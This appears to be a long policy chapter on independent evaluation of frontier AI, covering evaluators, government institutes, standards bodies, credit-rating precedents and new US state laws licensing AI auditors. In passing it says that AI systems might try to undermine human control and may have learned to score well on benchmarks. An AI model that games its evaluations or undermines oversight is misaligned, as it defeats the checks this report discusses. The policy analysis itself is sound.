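The evaluators have begun to look at other harms. Transluce published an evaluation of how models behave toward users with mental health problems, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks that auditors should cover. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a member of the Forum, warns that badly designed assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most. METR and Apollo Research, which have some of the deepest access, still work mainly on the risk of losing control of AI.

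An evaluator's outlook matters partly because the tests leave a lot to judgment. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies rarely make structured safety claims that an auditor could verify or refute, and a model may have learned to do well on the benchmarks. Anyone can see whether a battery catches fire when a laboratory drives a nail through it, but two honest AI evaluators could read the same evidence and reach different conclusions.

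### Dependence on the companies' goodwill

An evaluator that takes no money from a company still needs the company's permission to assess its models. If the evaluator publishes a harsh report, the company may not invite it back, and AEF-1 has no remedy for this. Kalkar and colleagues note that the companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing and what the public learns. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told Curi that the companies' current efforts were good but "only based on their goodwill".

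This is the strongest of the objections, and the evaluators mostly agree with it. The open letter's signatories ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, which suggests they consider neither secure now. Publishing the terms of access helps a little, because a company that suddenly shuts out METR will have to explain why. A legal duty would help more, and some US states have begun to write outside assessment into law.

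A company could still choose its favorite evaluator under such a duty, as device manufacturers chose their certifiers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. The company would then no longer control evaluators' payment, but it would still control their access to its models.

### Rivals and the developers' own forum

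Kalkar and colleagues write on behalf of a potential rival, the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation. They want evaluators to examine AI systems where people use them, including at banks, hospitals and employers, and they don't want an evaluation's funder to choose the evaluator. Rumman Chowdhury, who is part of the foundation, also signed the Forum's open letter, so the two groups agree on much about access and independence. They disagree mainly about which dangers deserve attention.

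Consultancies compete on size, since they could hire hundreds of people if clients paid for them. Anthropic has joined with Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice. But Accenture also sells consulting services built on Anthropic's models, and the letter's signatories want evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The defense contractor Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing tests measure only performance and not, for instance, how often a model writes insecure code.

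A commercial evaluator's position can change quickly. Scale AI announced in early 2025 that it was the first independent evaluator for the US government's AI safety institute. A few months later Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49 percent of the company.

AI developers have their own organization, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessors can confirm a company's own tests, try different methods or supply missing expertise. In the Forum's view, they complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, and developers would decide when to bring them in and how deeply they look. The Forum also acknowledges that few qualified assessors exist and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

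This description of outside evaluation could outlast any agreement with an evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) recommended that NIST add guidance on advanced AI to a planned standard for testing and evaluation, and pointed NIST to the practices documented in the Forum's own reports. If NIST agrees, the developers' view of when an outside assessment is appropriate could become official guidance, even if METR and its peers carry out the assessments.

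### How hard they would be to replace

In principle, a frontier developer could easily replace any of these evaluators. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. No product depends on an evaluator's report the way scanners depend on CVE numbers, and a company that stopped using AEF-1 would have nothing to rebuild. The teams are also small, with six METR staff at Anthropic and six Apollo staff at OpenAI. A large consultancy could hire twelve people in a month.

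A rival to METR could not quickly train experienced testers. An inexperienced tester may conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability when a better prompt or tool would have revealed it. METR's staff have also spent years learning how AI developers monitor their models, which no newcomer can learn from public documents. Most people with comparable experience work for the developers or for government institutes, and a rival that recruited from the developers would have the same conflicts of interest that critics object to now.

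METR would be the hardest to replace because Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen it and its refusal of lab funding is unusual. A company that swapped METR for a paid consultant soon after promising independent scrutiny would seem to be hiding something. That protection depends on METR's reputation, which a proven case of bias could destroy. The protection is also weaker in Washington, where some officials would welcome a different evaluator. Apollo Research and SecureBio are more specialized, and a developer that dropped either would struggle to find equal expertise in deception or biology. A rival with money and access could probably match most of the group within a year or two. Developers control that access, so they could speed up or block such a change.

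## Government institutes and formal standards bodies in AI evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, but it has no more legal power to examine an unreleased AI model than METR has. Both need the developer's permission. The institute does have public money, and it can use secret intelligence to judge threats to national security. It cites this access to intelligence as one reason for governments to run their own tests. Trade law favors standards from formal bodies such as ISO, and dozens of countries vote on them, but these bodies' main AI standards contain no test of what a frontier model can do.

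### Britain's institute and its access to models

Britain founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. The institute calls itself the first state-backed organization of its kind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, a figure from its parent department's annual report. They also count ten other countries with similar bodies, often set up with British help.

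The institute's access proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from it until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. Parliament could require companies to share models but has not done so, and the developers that matter most to the institute are American.

### Inspect

The institute's software is less exposed to such decisions. In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, a free toolkit for testing AI models. To test whether a model can find a password hidden on a server, for example, an evaluator writes a list of such tasks, gives the model a command line on a sealed-off machine, and sets a scoring rule, such as whether the answer contains the password. Inspect runs the model through the tasks, logs each step and calculates the score. To test another company's model, the evaluator changes the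 model's name and reruns the same file.

The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Inspect has more than 200 ready-made evaluations and over 240 code contributors. Other government institutions use Inspect, and a METR engineer calls it "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. These endorsements appear on the institute's own page, which is unlikely to include unfavorable ones. Apollo Research's decision to adopt Inspect is better evidence because it meant giving up software that worked. Apollo had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework, but *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) announced that it would drop that framework after a three-month trial. Apollo had found it painful to move its tests into partners' software, and it hoped that everyone would settle on Inspect for sharing tests.

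As in Arthur's model, each evaluator that adopts Inspect makes it more useful to the next, who can run the tests the others have written. But Inspect could become established even if the institute does not. Inspect will run any test, so its users do not have to accept the institute's view of which dangers matter. The code is also open, so others could maintain it if the institute lost its budget.

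The AI Security Institute now wants to influence how companies build models as well as how they test them. In October 2026, it announced work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, and stressed that it was not trying to mandate anything (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help set requirements for British firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which approves ISO 27001 certifiers, could then check the firms. That would give the institute a say in which evaluators count as competent, but ministers would first have to widen its remit.

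### The American center's three names

The American counterpart began inside NIST in 2023 as an AI safety institute. Taylor (2026), who helped set it up, describes its start in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. In Taylor's view, its consortium of more than 200 organizations succeeded and spread common practices in areas such as child safety and biological defense. Taylor sees the failure to place evaluators inside the AI companies as the mistake, though the team lacked both the money and the access to do so. METR and Apollo Research got evaluators inside AI companies in 2026.

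Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the center renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new government's priorities. By March 2026, the focus areas in a NIST (2026) presentation were the spread of American AI, its security, and competition with China.

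Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed national security testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The agreements let the center test models before and after release, and developers may give it versions with reduced safeguards or none (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). An unrestricted version lets testers measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack, which is hard to tell if the model refuses.

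The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, guarding against burdensome foreign regulation, and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Other countries may still use the center's methods, but they have little reason to regard it as neutral.

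*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In November 2026 the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems. Two anonymous former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could soften the center's findings, while others think the connection could bring it more money. Bills in Congress would give the center a role in licensing evaluators, but none has become law.

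The center still writes testing methods. NIST's AI news list includes a CAISSI draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task. Outsiders can therefore read how the center thinks others should test, but they can no longer see its own test results.

The US government's newest tests are secret too. According to Taylor, a June 2026 executive order provides for a classified benchmark of hacking ability to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". In August, Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) that the administration had settled the details of voluntary hacking tests for the most advanced American models. CBS News later reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had not released the testing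 framework.

Other evaluators cannot adopt a test without reading it, and Taylor wants a public set of tests alongside the classified ones. Publishing tests could show adversaries what to evade, but Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal computers are also public. The comparison is imperfect because secret keys keep a published cipher safe, while a developer can train a model on published test questions. NIST could avoid most of this problem by publishing its methods and keeping the questions private.

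Taylor also wants federal agencies to demand test results when they buy AI. The center already has an agreement with the government's purchasing agency to support evaluation during purchasing. A purchasing rule could spread a test quickly, though the "C2 by '92" rule mainly led agencies to buy what they would have bought anyway.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an alternative, a standards body funded by the frontier developers and modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Companies would volunteer models for it to test up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this would put measurement inside the institutions being measured.

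### Ten members and a first guidance document

In November 2024, Britain, the United States, the European Union and seven other members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member. The network, like the British and American institutes, has since dropped "safety" from its name, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It published its first best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026.

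The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and grade the answers with software. It recommends that they decide what they want to measure, choose a benchmark that measures it, and adjust prompts until the model performs as well as it can. They should also check a sample of the automatic grades against human ones. The guidance notes that a score of 10 percent may be strong or poor, depending on how people do on the same questions. It also warns that automation leads evaluators to favor whatever software can easily score.

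The guidance leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of uplift, and measurements of how a model tends to behave, and it mostly leaves out tests of AI agents. Much of the work of METR and Apollo Research falls into these categories. For agents, the guidance refers readers to other documents, including a protocol by METR, so a network of governments is referring evaluators to a private nonprofit's work on a subject it has yet to cover. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network's members will turn to agents next.

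On the subjects it does cover, the guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a CAISI document that was still a first draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* had invited comments on that draft until March 31, less than four months before the network finished its own text. American officials therefore influenced international guidance before they had finalized their own.

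### From a draft to an international vote

A formal standard takes longer because more people have to agree to it. In March 2025 NIST began a project to shorten the process by preparing "zero drafts", thorough early texts that standards committees could take up. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) sets out the plan for a standard on testing and evaluating AI. The last three steps below follow the general rules of ISO and the IEC.

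1. NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and collects comments on that.
2. It submits the draft to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.
3. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose the draft to SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO and the IEC run jointly.
4. The countries in SC 42 vote on whether to start the project, and at least five must promise to supply experts.
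5. The experts rewrite the text and work through objections until they reach consensus.
6. Countries vote on the result. At least two-thirds of the participating members that vote must be in favor, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.

When nobody abstains, the last condition is stricter than the two-thirds rule. SC 42 had 45 participating countries in 2025, each with one vote. If all 45 voted and no other country did, 30 votes in favor would meet the two-thirds rule, but the draft would need 34 because 12 votes against would exceed a quarter of the total.

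After the second step, NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor. The Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi write in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that an ISO standard usually takes 18 to 36 months. Taylor says frontier releases come about six months apart, so three to six generations of models could appear while the countries deliberate.

NIST left specific tests out of the outline for its planned standard, explaining that the field was changing too quickly. The standard would define terms and help organizations choose their own methods. A year later, a separate NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), took the same approach. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building one's own evaluations. These documents may settle what evaluators mean by "validation",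 but others will have to supply the tests.

The Frontier Model Forum offered its own reports to help fill that gap. Its comment on the outline contrasts an AI system that looks for pneumonia in X-rays, whose possible errors are well understood, with a general-purpose model whose abilities are hard to specify in advance. The Forum wanted the guidance on such models put in an appendix and the whole draft sent to SC 42.

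The Forum wants evaluators to consider "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Suppose 5 of every 100 novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, 15 with a rival's model, and 18 with the new model. The marginal risk is 13 percentage points compared with the search engine but only 3 compared with the rival. If each developer compared its model with the latest rival, every release could look nearly harmless while the total danger kept growing, much as small changes can add up when each new medical device is compared with the previous one. Marginal risk is reasonable to measure, but if a standard did not fix the baseline, developers could choose one that made their models look safer.

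### A certificate for the company

In 2023, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001, an AI standard that companies already use. It applies the method of ISO/IEC 27001 to AI, so auditors check that a company manages the risks of its AI systems as its own documents describe. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers that employ these auditors.

Neither standard includes a test of how dangerous a model is. A developer could release a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon and keep its certificate, as long as the developer had assessed that risk and accepted it under its own procedures.

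There is still a case for certifying the company rather than the model. Some of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed pointed out that developers change their models so often that a certificate for one model might soon lose its value. Users of ISO/IEC 42001 include Anthropic and the technology company Infosys, but interviewees considered this standard an exception and said adoption of international AI standards was generally low. Many found the number of competing documents overwhelming. AI also lacks a dominant type of buyer that could insist on a certificate, as a large retailer can with its suppliers.

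### Europe's late standards

The European Union gave formal standards a much larger role in its AI Act of 2024, which imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission asked the official European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to translate those duties into technical standards. A company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. It may prove compliance in another way, but few will want the expense and uncertainty.

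CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline in 2025. That October they announced measures to speed up the work, including publishing drafts without the usual final vote if they had passed an earlier one. A few weeks before, the European Ombudsman had opened an inquiry into how the standards were being developed. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) argues that the Commission has several strong ways to influence standards bodies, but that using them may damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardization. Skipping a vote carries a similar risk, since the right to vote is one of the main reasons to accept these bodies' standards.

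The first large group of high-risk duties was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement and gave the missing standards as a main reason. The amendment that followed delayed this group by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and moved the start date for a later group to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Business lobbying for lighter rules also contributed to the postponement, as did the slowness of many member states to name the authorities that would enforce the Act.

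No private test replaced the missing standards. Running evaluations in Inspect or hiring METR would not have given a company the legal presumption of conformity, so Europe waited for the standards bodies it had chosen.

### The Oxford argument for dividing the work

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with AI standards, and took fairness in language models as their test case. They argue that a manufacturer can build and test an older product, such as a shipping container, from a standard that gives its dimensions and required strength, but that an AI standard needs further documents specifying which tests to run and how. ISO's procedures are too slow to keep such documents current, and they depend on consensus, which rarely exists on new questions.

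Their solution is for formal bodies to standardize "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-established problems and especially management procedures. Government institutes and industry groups such as MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, would write the "leading-edge" specifications and cooperate with the formal bodies.

Roberts and Ziosi consider two alternatives. The first is to let new organizations replace the formal bodies entirely, as happened when OSI lost to networks that were already running. They reject this because companies had their own reason to cooperate on networking, since computers cannot communicate without a common protocol, whereas a chatbot works without a safety standard. AI companies therefore need outside pressure, which formal bodies can help supply through their links to regulators and certifiers. The second alternative is for ISO to use its fast procedures more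 often, but these are still slow compared with AI development, and their lighter scrutiny makes capture easier.

This division is sensible, though fairness is an unusually hard test case, and Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that it represents the whole field. People disagree about what fairness is, and one interviewee observed that a common American rule of thumb for fair hiring would be illegal to apply in Britain. Whether a model can break into a computer network is a more factual question, so countries might agree on a test for it more easily, even if the test needed replacing within a year.

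The arrangement would also give the faster organizations more power than the word "specification" suggests. If an ISO standard required "adequate" testing for dangerous abilities, the organizations that wrote the specification would decide what was adequate, much as the Orange Book's evaluators decided what its terms meant. The formal bodies would need to supervise these organizations closely. MLCommons has an official liaison with SC 42, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the government institutes' ties to it were weak.

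### Who gets to take part

The strongest argument for leaving more to formal bodies is their input legitimacy. SC 42 had 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and China takes part. One interviewee said the AI standards process was the most diverse they had joined. Inspect's users can suggest changes to its code, and anyone can send comments to NIST, but neither arrangement gives a country a vote on the final text.

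Many participants cannot make much use of that vote. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Delegations from poorer countries are smaller and often abstain. Large companies can also influence more than one country's vote by placing staff on several national committees.

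According to the interviewees, OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from SC 42 and preferred quicker forums. SC 42 therefore lacks many of the people who know the most about frontier models, and the people most exposed to those models have little time to attend. Efforts to include more people have slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. NIST uses zero drafts to invite comments earlier, when commenting takes less time, but some civil society participants doubted that anything short of full membership would give them real influence.

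### What slowness gives away

The organizations that already run frontier tests also choose them, partly because formal standards procedures are slow. METR, Apollo Research and several governments use the British institute's software, and the network's guidance refers readers to METR. A faster ISO would not have changed this much, because the test methods were unsettled. NIST omitted specific tests for that reason, and a committee that voted quickly in 2024 might have standardized a test that was useless for the next models.

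Elsewhere, working tests have not been enough to give an organization authority. European law names the bodies that write its standards, and when those bodies were late, the law's duties were postponed and nobody else was given their role. The British institute had some of the most widely used evaluation software in the world in September 2026 but lost its early access for 17 days.

An early test is most likely to gain official standing once formal bodies take up the subject, because a committee in a hurry prefers to start from a finished text. ISO and the IEC let outside organizations submit their own specifications for approval, and MLCommons or an institute could use this route. BSI took a similar shortcut with its security code in 2000, and most of that code's topics are still in the resulting standard.

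## Laws that decide who may evaluate AI

Anthropic could end its agreement with METR tomorrow without breaking any law. If a statute instead required it to hire from an official list of three evaluators that included METR, Anthropic could replace METR only with one of the other two, and a fourth evaluator would need government approval before it could win any clients. American states began passing laws about outside AI evaluators in 2026, and Congress is considering more. The history of credit ratings shows that a place on such a list can last a long time.

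### How three rating agencies stayed on top

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. John Moody began selling ratings of railroad bonds in 1909, and for about sixty years investors paid for ratings through subscriptions. By the early 1970s the agencies were instead charging the companies that issued the bonds, an arrangement called issuer-pays.

In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, allowed brokers to hold smaller reserves against bonds with good ratings. It had to specify whose ratings counted, since otherwise a broker could have bought a good rating from anybody. It chose agencies that were "nationally recognized", and Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch qualified at once. The SEC published no criteria for anyone else, and its staff looked mainly at whether investors already used an agency's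 ratings widely. A newcomer therefore needed customers to be recognized, but had trouble winning them without recognition. Over the next 25 years the SEC recognized only four more firms, and by the end of 2000 mergers had brought the total back to three.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's were already the leaders in 1975, so the rule did not create their lead. But it gave brokers, and later banks and money market funds under similar rules, a legal reason to prefer them.

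Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If one agency refused the top grade, triple-A, the bank could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. Of those Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83 percent later lost the grade.

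Issuer-pays contributed to the bad mortgage ratings, but so did the agencies' models, which relied on data from decades when house prices had rarely fallen across the whole country at once. Issuer-pays had worked tolerably for ordinary company bonds, probably because thousands of companies issue them and no agency depended on any one client. But a few large banks assembled most of the mortgage securities, so an agency that offended one could lose a large share of its fees. AI evaluation looks more like the mortgage business, since only a handful of frontier developers would be paying.

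Congress tried to open the SEC's list of recognized credit rating agencies to more firms in 2006, but the new law generally required applicants to have been in business for three years and to submit statements from ten large investors who had used their ratings for that long. Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, exaggerated its experience when it applied to rate more kinds of securities, and in 2013 the SEC barred it for 18 months from rating those securities as a recognized agency. Moody's and Standard & Poor's paid large settlements over their mortgage ratings but kept their recognition.

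In 2010 Congress also told regulators to take credit ratings out of their rules. The three largest agencies still accounted for about 95 percent of all outstanding ratings in the SEC's later reports, only slightly less than before the crisis, though smaller agencies have gained share in asset-backed securities. Investment guidelines and bond contracts still named the big agencies, so by then their lead did not depend on the rule that had protected it.

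### Four state laws

The table sets out the main state laws of 2026. Its entries for Illinois and Connecticut follow the summary in Kalkar and colleagues.

| Law | Who designates evaluators | Criteria | Must developers undergo evaluation? | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Expertise in assessing AI risk, technical staff, control of conflicts, independence from the client | No | Agency must set criteria by January 1, 2028 |
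| California AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors register with the same agency | Standards of independence, transparency and integrity | No | Auditors must register by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection | Expert-led bodies that assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state | No | Pilot program, enacted in May 2026 |

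California will have a list of approved AI evaluators, but nobody has to use them. Illinois requires audits but has no such list. Neither state has yet combined a list with a requirement, as the SEC did for credit rating agencies in 1975.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws in September 2026. The enacted text of *SB 813*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), gives the state little say over the content of an evaluation. An applicant to become an independent verification organization (IVO) proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges whether the applicant is good enough. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result, but an IVO that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

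An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission and had the state write minimum and advanced safety standards. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed the August 24 amendments that removed both, but still called a state framework for IVOs premature. There is a serious argument for waiting. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which discusses an earlier California law on frontier AI, warns that acting too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies", while acting too late could leave society exposed to serious harm.

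The amendments still left a need for standards. The agency must consider existing standards, including those published by AI auditors and AI developers, and its working groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. AEF-1, the evaluators' own rulebook, is an obvious candidate for the agency to consider. If California borrowed from it, the organizations that wrote it would meet the state's criteria from the first day, much as the BSI had an advantage when its security code became an ISO standard.

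Developers may use the list voluntarily because it could help them in court. Under SB 813, an audit that follows a recognized standard is relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system, though it doesn't settle the case. Connecticut offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A company that expects lawsuits could find that worth paying for, and its lawyers will probably prefer an auditor the judge has heard of.

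### What California's experts recommended

In September Newsom also ordered state agencies to move faster on both laws and convened four outside experts to advise on stronger ones. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on November 18. It mainly recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

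If the legislature agrees, California will have both an official list of evaluators and a legal duty for companies to hire one. Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research organization LawAI, who notes that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects the evaluators and who pays them. He found this encouraging, presumably because a later law could still improve on the payment rule in SB 813.

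The governor's office chose the reactions on that page, so they are almost all favorable, but they show that the idea has political support beyond Newsom, whose term ends in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with the legislature to put independent verification into law. AVERI, the think tank that promotes outside auditing, thought January was too late and asked Newsom to call a special session.

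### Other states and Congress

Virginia has enacted only a requirement to study whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would let the attorney general license IVOs that apply voluntarily, but it had not become law by October 2026.

Members of Congress have drafted several versions of a federal system. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license evaluators. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a narrower bill drawn from that draft, followed in July. It would have required an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least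 $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious proposals as of December 4: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that sets up evaluations and can block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would go furthest toward a licensing system because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

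The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues also report that its SI Force set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. That leaves about four weeks, enough time to hire an existing evaluator but far too little to build a new one.

The order of these dates could matter more than any single law. An auditor that a developer hires this December will have a year of experience when the Illinois audits begin in 2028, and it can cite that experience when California starts accepting applications. No legislature has chosen METR or any other evaluator as the authority, but evaluators who work in one round will look more qualified for the next.

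### Criteria that help incumbents and criteria that keep entry open

Several of the new laws require evaluators to prove their competence, which is reasonable but hard to do without access to developers' models. SB 813, for example, defines an IVO as an auditor with "demonstrated expertise". METR can cite years of work on unreleased models, but a university laboratory with a better test can cite only the test unless developers give it access. This could work like the SEC's "nationally recognized" requirement, although California's agency has to publish its criteria, which the SEC's staff never did.

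Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators directly, as forensic laboratories do. An accredited body would give evaluators cases with known answers, if possible mixed into their ordinary work so they couldn't tell which were tests. For AI, the body could hide a dangerous ability in a model and see which applicants find it. Finding it would be better evidence of a newcomer's skill than a long list of past clients. But nobody has yet created the tests or the bodies that would run them.

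Asking for documented methods is a smaller barrier, because a newcomer can write its methods down or use the free tests in Inspect. The barrier grows if officials approve only the methods they recognize because they lack the expertise to judge unfamiliar ones.

Independence rules can hurt incumbents. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have licensed only applicants that could demonstrate independence from the AI industry, and would have required them to examine the ties of their staff and leaders. A strict reading could exclude evaluators that employ many former staff of AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues also want to stop IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, which would hurt large consultancies such as Accenture most and give an advantage to small evaluators with no other business.

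Connecticut's limit of five IVOs closes the market most directly. A limit makes sense in a pilot, since officials can supervise five organizations more closely than fifty. But if the state kept the limit after the pilot, a sixth evaluator could enter only when one of the five left.

The laws and bills also differ in the grounds on which an evaluator can lose its status. California's agency must consider suspending an IVO for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation or weak cybersecurity, among other things. The Ohio bill and the July FRONTIER text would also let officials revoke a license when the evaluator's methods become obsolete, a ground that matters more for AI. SB 813 does not explicitly mention obsolete methods, though it requires the agency to keep its own criteria up to date.

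The FRONTIER text also has the strictest penalty for a wrong verdict. If a model that an IVO verified turned out to carry unacceptable risk, the government would have to revoke the IVO's license, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Under this rule, Moody's would very likely have lost its recognition after 2008. The rule gives evaluators a strong reason to report every doubt, which could make serious warnings harder to notice among minor ones.

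A threat to revoke an evaluator's license is credible only if others can take over its work. After the EU re-examined its medical-device certifiers, fewer remained, and they could not keep up with demand. If three licensed evaluators serve four developers that each need two assessments a year, each evaluator does fewer than three on average. Revoking one license would leave the other two evaluators with four each, so the government might hesitate to do it.

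Narrow designations may therefore do more for competition than easy revocation. Kalkar and colleagues propose approving an IVO only for defined kinds of work, so that an organization qualified to assess classroom tutoring software could not automatically assess hacking ability. A group with ten biologists could then qualify to assess biological risks without hiring security experts, and several specialists could bid together if one of them took responsibility for the result. The proposal would also reduce paperwork for small evaluators and set aside grants for new ones. California's criteria allow the agency to do much of this but do not require it.

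### Separating payment from the choice of evaluator

Developers and device makers have usually chosen the organizations that evaluate them. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies keep paying for evaluations but no longer choose who does them.

1. A law would require companies to pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation their systems need.
2. A fund administrator would collect the money. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would take part in governing it.
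3. Approved IVOs would bid for each evaluation with a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
4. A committee would reject technically weak plans and compare costs only among the rest. Where several IVOs qualified, it would rotate the work or hold an open competition, without favoring incumbents.
5. The IVO would receive its payment in stages as it completed the work, whatever it found.

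A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not pick a friendlier one. Part of the fund would also pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

An evaluator with four clients that each pay it the same amount loses a quarter of its income if one leaves over a harsh report. Under the fund, the client cannot leave, and the evaluator's next assignment depends on what the committee thinks of its work.

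The proposal also covers evaluators' access to company information, which money alone cannot secure. If a company refused to hand it over, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding documents.

The precedents fit only partly. Kalkar and colleagues cite the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Those companies must pay fees to the board, but the fees fund its supervision, and each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The FDA is a closer match because drug makers have paid fees toward its reviews since 1992 without choosing the reviewer, but it is a government agency. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, gets its money from a trust that Meta cannot take back. The trust initially provided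 $130 million over six years, but the board still needs Meta to add more.

Congress considered a similar idea for credit ratings in 2010, when the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would have assigned agencies to rate new structured securities. The final law required a study instead, and the SEC never created the board. The agencies and many issuers opposed the idea, and AI developers would have similar reasons to oppose a fund that took away their choice of evaluator.

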